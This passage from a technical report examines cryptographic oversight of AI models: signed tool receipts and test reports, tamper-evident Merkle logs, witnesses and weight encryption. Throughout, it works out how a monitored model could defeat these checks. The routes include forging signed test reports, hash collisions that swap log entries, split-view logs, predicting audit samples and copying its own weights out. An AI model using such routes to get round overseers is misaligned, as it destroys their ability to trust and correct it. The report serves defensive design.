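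Anthropic and Aumasson could both be right, because Anthropic's warning is mostly about neglected ciphers and Aumasson's detailed case is about the best-studied ones. The AES work supports Aumasson where their claims come closest to overlapping, since a strong model used a billion tokens on the cipher and got no further than the seven rounds that people had already reached. Aumasson regards that failure as perhaps more significant than the speedup. However, it is evidence about one model in mid-2026, and a stronger one might do better.

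Aumasson's broader prediction, about established schemes of every kind, is more doubtful. If the undisclosed weakness applies to the 256-bit curves, the prediction failed within about three months. Elliptic curves have the rich mathematical structure that Aumasson says symmetric ciphers lack, so such a failure would not undermine the argument about symmetric cryptography and would even illustrate its logic.

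### Where the results fall among the scenarios

Scenario A assumes that RSA and elliptic curves both fail, scenario B adds structured lattices, and scenario C adds symmetric ciphers and hash functions.

| Result | Relevant scenario | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | B | Ended one undeployed candidate; no effect on ML-KEM or ML-DSA |
| AES, LEA and Serpent | C | Better attacks on versions with fewer rounds; full ciphers unaffected |
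| MiniMax's hash collisions | C | Complete breaks of two designs outside the standards; SHA-2 and SHA-3 unaffected |
| MiniMax's attacks on LOCKER, ROLLO-I and McEliece contest keys | None directly | Reduce confidence in some alternatives to lattices |
| Anthropic's lattice papers | B | Asymptotic and quantum; no practical effect at real key sizes |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, reportedly in elliptic curves | A | Affect deployed cryptography; curves and severity not public |

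Scenario A is the only one supported by a finding about cryptography in use, and the finding supports only half of it. RSA relies on a different mathematical problem from elliptic curves, so an attack on one does not necessarily help with the other. An overseer can therefore reasonably treat 256-bit elliptic curves as suspect now, while still using RSA at 3,072 bits or more as a temporary measure.

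Scenario B would need a much larger step. Someone would have to turn an asymptotic quantum speedup into an attack that works at n = 256, and the attack would also have to run on ordinary computers for a monitored model to use it. For scenario C, the public record contains no sign of a weakness in full AES or SHA-256. The more realistic danger in symmetric cryptography is that a poorly examined part of an overseer's system uses an obscure cipher or hash function, or combines good ones in an unusual way.

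## Signed tool outputs

If the weakness reported in elliptic curves turns out to be serious, signed tool outputs will be among the first oversight mechanisms affected, because many current designs use elliptic-curve signatures. The mechanism addresses the problem that when a model requests a web search, a test run or a database query, the people it reports the result to never see the reply themselves.

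*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the assistant contacted the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that they concern the deadline. Any of these can be false without an intent to deceive, since language models often invent results. An overseer also has to consider that a model might falsely report that a test passed because it would benefit from doing so.

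### One signed test report

Suppose a coding model has changed a program, and the overseer will deploy the new version only if it passes its tests. A test runner, a separate program with its own private key, runs 412 tests, and three fail. The report then reaches the overseer as follows.

1. Before the run, the overseer's checking program sends the runner a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
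2. The runner runs the tests and computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of the full report.
3. The runner writes a short receipt containing its own name, the fingerprint of the code it tested, the fingerprint of the report, the nonce and the time. It signs the receipt with its private key.
4. The model receives the report and the receipt and passes both on.
5. The checker hashes the report and compares the result with the fingerprint in the receipt. It verifies the signature with the runner's public key, and confirms that the code fingerprint is the right one, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the time is recent.

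If the model changes "3 failed" to "0 failed", the report's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the receipt. If it also puts the new fingerprint in the receipt, the signature is no longer valid. A genuine clean report from last week has the wrong nonce, and one on another program has the wrong code fingerprint.

In *Epistemic Guard* (2026), each receipt contains the tool's name and arguments, a SHA-256 fingerprint of the output, the time, and a signature made with Ed25519, a popular scheme based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The software has no function for signing the model's own prose. Basu's system uses HMAC-SHA256, a message authentication code (MAC), and gives the key to the *runtime*, the program that runs the tools for the model.

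A signature or tag protects only the data it covers. Basu lists the number of results among the protected fields, but the published formula for the tag leaves it out. A checker can still verify the number by recounting the results in the raw output, whose fingerprint the tag covers.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with an injected error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. The overall detection rate of 91% is hard to reconcile with the average of 87% across the six types of error, since each type appears equally often. The misses did not come from broken cryptography. Most of the difficulty presumably lies in matching a sentence of prose to the right receipt.

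### Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) have the broader aim of proving that an agent's whole course of action was authorised and its record is genuine. The tools in their design sign nothing. The model proposes an action, a *gateway* signs a decision to allow or deny it, an *effector* carries it out, and a *recorder* signs an entry containing the fingerprint of the previous entry. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything.

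In one worked example, an agent looks up two weeks of prices for a company's shares. Someone later replaces the stored web response with one that contains different prices. The fingerprint of the new response doesn't match the one in the signed entry, so the validator rejects the record.

The main theorem limits the probability that an attacker gets the validator to accept a record that violates one of the system's guarantees. In simplified notation, the limit is

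q₁F₁ + q₂F₂ + q₃²C + D.

F₁ is the attacker's chance of forging a gateway signature, F₂ is the chance of forging a recorder signature, and C is the chance of finding a hash collision. The q's are the numbers of gateway decisions, recorder entries and hashes. D is the sum of the terms for three deployment failures: an unrecorded action, an undeclared input, and a clock that ran backwards. The proof also assumes that both signing keys stay secret.

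A signature scheme is unforgeable if an attacker who can request signatures on any messages it likes still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. This definition suits a monitored model, which can call tools thousands of times and study the signatures they return.

If the gateway makes about a million decisions (2²⁰) and the model's chance of forging a signature, F₁, is 2⁻⁶⁰, the first term is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the model knows an attack that always works, F₁ is 1 and the limit exceeds a million. No probability can be greater than 1, so the theorem is still true but no longer rules anything out. An overseer who estimates F₁ from published attacks assumes that the model knows no better attack.

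Rhodes and Kang explicitly exclude "broken primitives" from their guarantees. Their prototype rejected all 20,000 records that they had tampered with or that bypassed the gateway, but none of these tests involved a forged signature. The deployment term also depends partly on the cryptography, because their argument that every action reaches the record relies on the effector waiting for a signed acknowledgement from the recorder. A model that could forge this acknowledgement could keep an action out of the record.

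### Signing the instructions

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) addresses *prompt injection*, in which someone hides commands in a document or web page that the model will read. The system signs the instructions given to an agent but not the tool outputs. It treats all tool outputs as untrusted and limits what the model can do after reading them.

A staff member writes out the permitted steps in advance, such as retrieving the ledger, drafting a quarterly report, waiting for human review and sending the result to two named people. Working backward from the last step, the software adds to each step the hash of the step after it. The staff member then signs the hash of the first step together with the number of steps. This one signature covers the whole sequence, and the system can check each step by computing a single hash. It allows a tool call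 only if the call fits the current step.

Under the first theorem, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of getting approval for an action outside the signed steps if the signature scheme is unforgeable and the hash function resists collisions. A second theorem extends this result to commands hidden in tool outputs, provided all untrusted text stays outside the signed part.

The prototype uses Ed25519 and SHA-256. On a standard set of injection attacks, the success rate with the prototype was zero for three of four models, one of which had already resisted every attack without it. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, stayed at 8.3% because one task counted any mention of a certain hotel as a success. For attacks that keep the right tool but change a detail such as the payee, the defence cut the success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 100% to zero. On 30 office tasks with no attack, the restrictions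 lowered the agent's utility score from 49.0% to 40.5%.

A model that can forge the signature can write its own list of permitted steps, while a weakness in the hash function might let it replace a single step and keep the genuine signature. Replacing a step requires a second preimage if a person wrote the steps alone, but if the model helped draft them, a collision may be enough, and collisions are far easier to find. A collision may also be enough to replace the test report, because code written by the model can print text into it.

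### Signed answers and private data

In the test report example, the overseer can read everything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers cases where the overseer must not see the evidence. For example, an AI system might conclude from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound but has no right to see the records, and evaluating them requires a physician.

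Chiesa and colleagues call the physician an *oracle*, a source of answers that no calculation can replace. A *zero-knowledge* proof would convince the employer that the conclusion follows, while revealing nothing else about the records. They prove that no method can produce such a proof for every computation that depends on an oracle, even if the checker has as much time as the computation took. This is because the checker can confirm an oracle's answer only by asking the question again, and the question may contain the private data.

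The obstacle disappears if the physician signs each question together with its answer, because anyone with the public key can then recognise a genuine answer without asking again. The AI system proves in zero knowledge that it has a set of records and a list of signed answers that together support the conclusion. The theorem is that this works for every such computation, with only a negligible chance that the checker accepts a false conclusion. The proof shows that a false conclusion can pass only if it rests on a forgery, meaning a validly signed answer that the oracle never gave.

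The construction needs only collision-resistant hash functions, since both the signatures and the zero-knowledge proof can be built from them. It therefore survives scenarios A and B. A forgery would be harder to notice in this design than in the others, because the checker never sees the questions or the answers. An overseer reading a forged test report, by contrast, might wonder why a difficult change passed every test.

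### What agent standards use

The standard closest to wide use addresses a related problem, how agents can sign their web requests so that websites recognise them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a draft for the internet standards body IETF. Each signature comes with a creation time, an expiry time and a key identifier, and a website may also ask for a nonce. The draft specifies identifiers for RSA, elliptic-curve and Ed25519 keys, all of which fail in scenario A. A personal blog, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Ed25519 dominates early implementations and that the internet company Cloudflare accepts only Ed25519.

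These signatures cover the agent's requests but not the responses it receives, and by default they leave out the request body. A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request, but not that the agent is honest or has permission to do what it asks. The draft also has no way to revoke a key. An operator who learns that a key is compromised can remove it from the published list, but websites will accept it until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

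Some AI companies also sign parts of their models' output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods, reports that Anthropic signs its models' reasoning and that Google signs reasoning and tool calls. It found no signing of individual calls at OpenAI or on Amazon's Bedrock service. The signatures let a company recognise its own model's text when a customer sends it back. They don't cover the tool's reply, and outsiders cannot use them to establish where the text came from.

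*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme closer to the test report, because the service that receives an agent's request attests to what happened. The paper cites two IETF drafts on signed receipts.

### When a valid signature stops being evidence

If the runner in scenario A signs test reports with Ed25519, a model that can work out the private key from the public one can sign its own report showing no failures. The checker accepts this report because the fingerprint matches, the signature is valid, the nonce is right and the time is recent. Nothing in the receipt distinguishes it from a genuine one.

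A forger can also choose the time on a receipt, because the time is part of what the key's holder signs. Once an overseer learns that a scheme has failed, every receipt the model carried since some unknown date is therefore in doubt. For the reported elliptic-curve weakness, that would include receipts from at least the month before the first public warning.

| Design | What it authenticates | Method | Fails first in |
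|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | Tool results | HMAC-SHA256 | Scenario C |
| *Epistemic Guard* | Tool results | Ed25519 | Scenario A |
| Rhodes and Kang | Decisions and records of actions | Any unforgeable signature | Depends on the scheme |
| Weng and colleagues | Instructions | Ed25519 in the prototype | Scenario A |
| Chiesa and colleagues | Answers from an oracle | Signatures, which can be hash-based | Scenario C if hash-based |
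| Meunier and Major | Agents' web requests | RSA or elliptic curves | Scenario A |

Weng and colleagues note that their design would also work with post-quantum signatures. If the runner switched to ML-DSA, its receipts would be secure in scenario A but not in scenario B. With SLH-DSA or a MAC, they would be secure in both. In scenario C, the fingerprint fails along with the signature or tag, so the receipt is no better evidence than the model's own claim.

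### What the signature never proved

Even a perfect signature proves only where a result came from. Chiesa and colleagues write that their check ensures that the answers are signed, "not that its answers agree with *f*", where *f* is the oracle, so they have to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. In Basu's tests, 1.3% of the claims with the highest trust rating were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data with a valid receipt.

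The test runner has the same limits. It will sign a passing report even if the test suite checks almost nothing, and if the model wrote the tests, that report is weak evidence that the program works. A search tool can likewise sign an accurate copy of a page that is full of errors.

If some tests fail at random, a model could also run the suite ten times and pass on only the best of the genuine reports. The nonce prevents this only if the runner accepts each nonce once. Basu's runtime issues one receipt for every tool call and keeps the full list, so the overseer can see the calls the model left out.

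### Taking the model out of the delivery

The test report in the example needs a signature only because the model passes it to the overseer. If the runner also sends a copy directly to the overseer, the overseer can read that copy and ignore the model's. Forging a signature then helps the model only if it can also put data into the direct channel. This protection holds in scenario C if access to the channel is physically limited.

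An ordinary encrypted internet connection isn't enough, because it usually relies on RSA or elliptic curves to identify the other end. A model that could break those and reach the network might pose as the runner. A dedicated cable is safer, as is a connection between two programs on a machine that the model cannot access. In Basu's design, which is already close to this, the runtime calls the tool and stores the receipt before showing the model the output, so a checker can look the receipt up in the runtime's own list. An invented receipt is missing from the list even if its tag is valid. The model must not be able to write to this list or to logs of tool outputs.

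Direct delivery is harder when the tool belongs to someone else. A search company has no connection to the overseer's checker, so software under the overseer's control has to make the request and record the reply. Basu also notes that some autonomous agents make their own tool calls, and the runtime cannot issue receipts for calls it never handles.

When messages must still cross a shared network, a MAC is a better choice than an elliptic-curve signature because it remains secure in scenarios A and B. Meunier and Major forbid MACs in their standard because a shared secret makes it impossible to prove who signed. That objection matters when an agent deals with thousands of unrelated websites, but much less when the overseer owns both the runner and the checker and doesn't need to prove to anyone else who signed.

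The key must not be stored in any file, setting or program memory that the model can read. Designs that derive several keys from one secret need particular care. *Epistemic Guard* derives five signing keys from a single seed, so anyone who reads the seed can derive all five. For protection in scenario C, the overseer can use one-time authentication codes, which need a new random key for each message. At 32 bytes per key, a million messages would need 32 megabytes of keys, which the overseer could easily load onto both machines in advance.

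Rerunning tool calls requires no cryptography. The overseer repeats the test run on a clean machine and compares the results. A rerun calls the tools again, unlike the replay that Rhodes and Kang describe. Their third theorem guarantees that replaying a valid record gives the same final result, but the replay takes the tools' responses from the record, so it would reproduce a forged response without revealing the forgery.

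Rerunning every call would double the computation, so overseers will usually take a sample. If they rerun a random fraction p of calls and the model has faked k results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5%, a single fake has a 5% chance of detection, 20 fakes have a 64% chance and 59 have a 95% chance. Sampling will probably miss a model that fakes only one result, when it matters most, so the overseer should rerun every call that decides something important, such as whether to deploy a program, and sample the rest. The model must also be unable to predict which calls will be sampled. A model that is strong at cryptanalysis might predict the output of a weak random-number generator, so physical randomness is safer.

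Some results are easier to repeat than others. Tests give the same result each time if nothing in them depends on timing or chance. A database query does so only if the overseer has kept a copy of the data from when the query first ran. Web pages change, and sites block repeated visits. Basu blames such problems for the system's lowest detection rate, 78.4% for invented sources. A payment or a sent email can't be repeated just to check it, so the overseer has to confirm it with the bank or mail server.

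## Tamper-evident logs

Rerunning a test can check a single result, but an overseer investigating an incident months later needs a record of everything the model did. That record is good evidence only if nobody has changed, removed or added entries afterwards. Access controls help, but a model that has administrator rights on the logging machine, or finds a bug there, can edit the file. A *tamper-evident* log lets anyone who has a short fingerprint of the log from before such an edit detect the change, though it doesn't prevent it.

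### From a chain to a tree

The simplest design is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. They can update the hash in entry 4, but that changes entry 4's own hash, so they must also update entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. Removing or inserting an entry has the same effect. An overseer who saved the final hash can later recompute the chain and detect any change to the entries it covers.

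The noted hash is essential because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash in it. Rhodes and Kang, whose recorder uses a hash chain, include this case among their counterexamples, describing a recorder that replaces an event afterwards and generates a new seal to match.

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of 1,048,576 entries, an auditor who knows only the final hash needs at least one 32-byte hash for every later entry, or about 34 megabytes. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far less. With eight entries it looks like this:

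```
               R
           /       \
         E           F
       /   \       /   \
      A     B     C     D
     / \   / \   / \   / \
    1   2 3   4 5   6 7   8
```

The numbers are the hashes of the eight entries. The software hashes them in pairs to get A, B, C and D, hashes those in pairs to get E and F, and hashes E and F together to get the *root*, R. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path above it, including R.

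An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 6, the log's server sends the auditor the three hashes 5, D and E. The auditor hashes entry 6, combines the result with 5 to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F to get R. If this matches the root the auditor already trusts, entry 6 is in the log. The proof is 3 × 32 = 96 bytes long, and each doubling of the log adds one hash. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

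A *consistency proof* shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the overseer saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The server sends the hashes E, which covers entries 1 to 4, C, which covers 5 and 6, and D, which covers 7 and 8. The overseer combines E and C to recompute the old root, then combines C with D to get F, and E with F to get the new root, R. Since both calculations use E and C, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the maximum size of such a proof, which for 1,048,576 entries is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

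Their design also adds one byte to an entry before hashing it and a different byte to a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could present the pair of hashes beneath A as a log entry, and it would pass the check without anyone breaking the hash function.

### Tree heads and witnesses

To give auditors a trustworthy root to compare against, the log regularly signs its current root and size. The result is called a *signed tree head*, or checkpoint. Under the specification *tlog checkpoint*, a log must never sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who finds two such checkpoints can prove that the operator misbehaved.

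A dishonest operator, or a model that has taken over the operator's server, can keep two versions of the log and show one to the overseer and the other to a regulator. Both versions pass every check, so neither reader notices this *split view* unless they compare tree heads. The original specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), presented this comparison as a way to avoid trusting logs blindly. Version 2.0 of the specification, however, defines no method of comparison and tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party.

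Independent *witnesses* now fill part of this gap. In *tlog witness*, a log sends a witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from an earlier one, and the witness returns its own signature. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, readers can require a minimum number of these signatures before trusting a proof. If they require four out of five, any two sets of four share at least three witnesses, so at least three would have to sign contradictory checkpoints to create a split view.

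### Certificate Transparency and Sigstore

The largest deployed use of tamper-evident logs is Certificate Transparency, which protects secure websites. Browsers use certificates to identify which public key belongs to a site, and hundreds of organisations have been able to issue one for any site. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate unless log operators have signed promises to publish it, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

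Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. A six-month section of one of its old logs filled 7 to 10 terabytes, and running the logs cost nearly a million dollars a year. Let's Encrypt has moved to a cheaper design that serves the tree as ordinary files. C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API* specifies this design, which keeps the hashes and signatures of the 2013 standard.

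Sigstore does a similar job for software. Developers sign their packages, and a log called Rekor records the signatures, so a developer can discover that someone else has signed in their name. The package collections npm and PyPI use Sigstore. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log and promised built-in witnessing, which the project's release notes list as enabled a month later.

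| System | Hash function | Signatures on tree heads |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | SHA-256 | P-256 elliptic curve, or RSA with at least 2,048 bits |
| Rekor, version 1 | SHA-256 | P-256 elliptic curve |
| Rekor, version 2 | SHA-256 | Ed25519 |
| Witnesses | SHA-256 | Ed25519 or ML-DSA-44 |

Most of these signatures use 256-bit elliptic curves, which are now suspect. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling require an operator who wants to retire an algorithm to freeze the log and start a new one, rather than switch schemes within the same log. Operators already start new logs regularly. Let's Encrypt starts a new section every six months, and Sigstore plans to replace its log instance periodically, with the year in each address. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes another preparation, a setting that lets operators choose which signature algorithms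 their servers accept from clients. Operators can use it to accept only post-quantum algorithms.

### Logs of what AI agents do

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, which records agents' actions in a log modelled on Certificate Transparency, and says that no one had done this before at the operating-system level. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which records decisions about whether an AI system's action complies with policy. The paper describes it as a local evidence mechanism, not a transparency log, so an overseer who doubts the machine's owner would also need an outside check.

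Time and storage are not much of an obstacle to keeping tamper-evident logs. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run of an agent, and a typical run of eight events took 1.1 kilobytes after compression. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of records would take 330 megabytes. Keeping the web pages and tool responses that the agent read could multiply the storage by 10 to 100.

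Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence, so a provider might comply with them using an ordinary database that an administrator can edit.

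### If a model can forge tree heads

In scenario A, a model that can work out a log's private key from its public key can sign any root. If it also controls what the log's readers receive, it can show the overseer a log that omits an action and show everyone else the real one. Witnesses that sign with Ed25519 don't help, because the model can forge their signatures too.

Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* points out that a forger could also sabotage an honest log. The forger signs a root that contradicts the real one, which makes the operator appear to have cheated, and readers cannot tell which signature is genuine. An operator who really did cheat could likewise blame a forger, so contradictory checkpoints would no longer prove who is at fault.

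The hash function still works in this scenario, so keeping an old root gives a reader substantial protection. An overseer who saved the root when the log had six entries will reject any tree that changes one of those six, whoever appears to have signed it, because no valid consistency proof exists. The forger can invent only entries after the sixth. A reader with no saved root does not have this protection. Storing one root every hour for ten years takes less than three megabytes, so a reader can keep them all.

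Post-quantum signatures would fix the remaining problems, and log operators have made more progress in adopting them than the designers of signed tool outputs. Transparency.dev reports that its log software now supports ML-DSA and that Google's test witnesses already sign with it. The cosignature specification recommends ML-DSA for all new witnesses.

*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) proposes that Rekor sign everything twice, once with an elliptic curve and once with ML-DSA-87. Changing the verification software took about ten lines of code, but a log entry would grow from about 1.7 to 6.4 kilobytes. *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* (Hayden-IO) similarly proposes using Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 in version 2 of Rekor. Both proposals leave developers' own signatures unprotected. A forger could still sign a malicious package in a developer's name, but would have to enter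 the signature in the log, where the developer could find it.

Double signatures work in scenario A but not in scenario B, where ML-DSA fails too. For a log of agent activity, the overseer could add a hash-based signature to each tree head. Its large size would matter little, since one signature covers every entry in the tree. Size is a much bigger problem on the web, where each certificate carries at least two log signatures of its own. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve one. Google (2026) therefore has no immediate plan for Chrome to accept traditional certificates with post-quantum signatures. The working alternative, Merkle Tree Certificates, lets one signature cover a batch of certificates.

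### If a model can find collisions

A collision is more dangerous than a forged signature because it leaves no contradiction to find. Suppose the model can produce two versions of entry 6 with the same hash, one harmless and one recording a forbidden command. Someone with access to the storage can later replace whichever version was logged with the other. C, F and R don't change, so all the inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and witness signatures remain valid.

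The model must prepare both versions of an entry before the log records either one, so it needs to control enough of the entry's content. An agent often has that control because its log contains commands, code and messages that it wrote. It has much less control over an entry that consists of a timestamp, a tool's name and a sensor reading.

The logging software can make this harder by adding a fresh random number to the start of each entry after the model submits its text. The model then has to find two texts that collide without knowing which number will precede them. This protection fails if the log stores only a fingerprint that someone else computed, because the two texts may already share that fingerprint. The logging software should therefore receive the full text and do all the hashing itself.

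### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

Two widely used hash functions are no longer resistant to collisions: MD5, which Ron Rivest published in 1992, and SHA-1, which the US government standardised in 1995.

| Year | Function | Result | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | MD5 | First collision | About an hour on an IBM server |
| 2006 | MD5 | Faster collisions | About a minute on a laptop |
| 2008 | MD5 | A fake certificate authority that browsers would have trusted | About 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for a day or two |
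| 2005 | SHA-1 | Theoretical attack | 2⁶⁹ operations, not carried out |
| 2017 | SHA-1 | First collision | 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time |
| 2020 | SHA-1 | Collision between inputs with different, freely chosen beginnings | Two months on 900 graphics cards, about $75,000 |

The 2008 and 2020 results are the most relevant to logs because they let an attacker freely choose how each input begins. One input can then be an innocent record and the other a record of something quite different. In a basic collision, the two inputs differ only in some meaningless data, which limits what an attacker can achieve by swapping them.

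SHA-1's users had twelve years of warning between the theoretical attack and the first collision, and the major browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates by early 2017. Even so, NIST did not announce a final retirement date until December 2022, and it set that date at the end of 2030. Certificate authorities responded to the MD5 attack partly by putting random serial numbers near the start of certificates, a defence that a log can also use.

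In 2012, security researchers found that an espionage program called Flame had used an MD5 collision to pose as a Microsoft update. Cryptanalysts who studied the collision concluded that Flame's makers had found it with an unpublished method. MD5 collisions were already public knowledge, so Microsoft was wrong to still be using the function. But Flame also shows that attackers can be ahead of published research on hash functions, and AI systems might be too.

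### If a model can find second preimages

To replace an entry it had no part in writing, a model needs a second preimage, which is different data with the same hash. A model that could find second preimages could rewrite any entry in the log, including a human reviewer's objection or an alarm from a monitoring program. Random numbers at the start of entries would not stop the model, because it could read them in the finished log.

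History suggests that this failure is much less likely than a collision. MD5 has been unfit for signatures for two decades, yet the best published method of finding an input for a given MD5 hash still takes about 2¹²³ operations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for brute force.

A large log gives the attacker more targets. If matching the hash of any one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries is enough, brute force on SHA-256 takes about 2²³⁶ attempts instead of 2²⁵⁶, which is still far from feasible. The replacement must also be a plausible log entry rather than random bytes.

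### Copies and write-once storage

If a second organisation copied the log last year and kept the copy where the attacker cannot reach it, it can compare that copy with today's version byte by byte and find any replaced entry, even if the hashes match. This comparison needs no hardness assumption, so it works in scenario C.

Anyone may download Certificate Transparency logs, so other parties can hold copies. According to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, the monitoring company SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every log. To rewrite the history of web certificates, a model would have to alter that database as well as the original logs and any other copies.

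A witness that keeps only the root of the tree gives weaker protection than a full copy. It can detect a split view, but it cannot detect someone replacing an entry with another that has the same hash, because the root stays the same. Anchoring a root on a blockchain has the same limit, because the blockchain holds only the root, however many computers store it.

Agent logs often contain private messages and business secrets, so an overseer can't publish them the way certificate authorities publish certificates. It can instead publish the roots and give full copies to a few parties, such as an outside auditor and a separate team within the company. These parties should receive the copies without relying on suspect cryptography, for example on a physical disk, and store them on machines the model cannot reach. Encrypting the copies keeps them secret only while the cipher is unbroken.

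Write-once storage gives similar protection within one organisation. Some tapes and optical discs physically prevent overwriting, while other products prevent it in software, which a bug may let a model bypass. *Right to History* cites an earlier design, Attested Append-Only Memory, that builds the rule into the small part of a system that everything else has to trust. The US rule on brokers' electronic records long required write-once storage, but since an amendment adopted in 2022 it also allows a complete audit trail as an alternative. Neither write-once storage nor an audit trail would reveal that somebody had replaced the whole device, so the overseer still needs to control physical access or keep a second copy elsewhere.

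### Renewing old records

Some records must remain credible for longer than a cryptographic algorithm can be expected to stay secure. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) mentions archives that must keep signed documents for 30 years or more. The standard relies on timestamps, which are signed statements from a trusted service that certain data existed at a certain time. Before a timestamp's algorithm becomes weak, the archive obtains a new timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm.

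If only the signature scheme is weakening, the archive can hash the old timestamp and have it timestamped again, without reading the documents. This *timestamp renewal* would be enough for a log whose elliptic-curve signatures are in doubt.

If the hash function is weakening, the archive needs *hash-tree renewal*, which means reading every document and hashing it again with a new function. In the eight-entry log, using the new function to timestamp only the old root, R, would not be enough. A model that can find second preimages for the old function could replace entry 3 with different data that has the same old hash. R would not change, so the new timestamp would still appear to cover the log. If the overseer had hashed entry 3 itself with the new function, the replacement would not match.

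Renewing most logs takes little work. Reading and hashing 10 terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes less than three hours. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library, supports both kinds of renewal (*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*). *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) presents ways to migrate existing industrial logs whose evidence records have a fixed size.

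Renewal cannot restore anything that somebody has already changed. If a model replaced an entry with a colliding one before the renewal, the new hash will protect the replacement. An overseer with an independent copy should compare it with the log before renewing. A Merkle tree lets an archive delete one document, perhaps for privacy reasons, without affecting the proofs for the others, but nobody can rehash the deleted document at a later renewal.

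The hardest part is timing. Gondrom and colleagues tell archives to watch for news that an algorithm is weakening, but their standard doesn't specify where that news should come from. Their example list of expiry dates gives SHA-1 as valid until 2010. An archive that followed it would have finished replacing SHA-1 seven years before the first public collision. There might be no such margin with a monitored model, since it could find an attack, as happened with HAWK, before the public hears of any weakness.

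An overseer can rely less on news of attacks on a hash function by renewing the log on a fixed schedule. Another option is to use two hash functions of different design from the start, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, so that a replacement entry would have to match both hashes. Certificate Transparency doesn't allow two hash functions in one log because that would add complexity, but an overseer can run two separate logs of the same events.

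### False and missing entries

No log can detect an entry that was false when written. If a model deletes a file and records that it made a backup, the tree will preserve the false statement as securely as a true one. Certificate Transparency has the same limit. Laurie and colleagues write that the logs do not themselves detect wrongly issued certificates and rely on site owners to look for them. In an agent's log, the program that carries out the action should therefore write the entry.

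A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an action that was never recorded. In the original Certificate Transparency design, a log immediately returns a promise to include a certificate but conventionally has 24 hours to add it. The log may also show auditors a tree head that is a day old, so a wrongly issued certificate could be in use for up to 48 hours before they could see it. An AI agent could do a great deal in that time. Let's Encrypt's newer logs add the certificate before returning the promise, which slightly delays the reply.

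Agent logs can follow the same order by holding back each action until its entry is stored. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures the overhead of making a record durable before confirming it, and whether the record can be recovered later. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, recording and sealing took 0.8 milliseconds, a delay few users of agents would notice.

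## Encrypted model weights and attested hardware

Logs and signed receipts cover what a model does on machines the overseer controls. If someone copies the weights to a machine elsewhere, the copy runs without any of that oversight, and the overseer can't switch it off. Developers therefore encrypt the weights and try to ensure that only approved machines can decrypt them.

Encrypted model weights and attested hardware are mainly meant to stop outside thieves and dishonest employees. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are attractive to steal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with the weights avoids nearly all of the expense.

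The model itself could also steal the weights. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists this among the dangers, describing an AI system that copies itself out and spreads beyond control. A model doesn't gain access to the file containing its weights just by being run. But developers use models as coding agents on their own networks, and such an agent might be able to reach the storage that holds the encrypted file.

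### At rest

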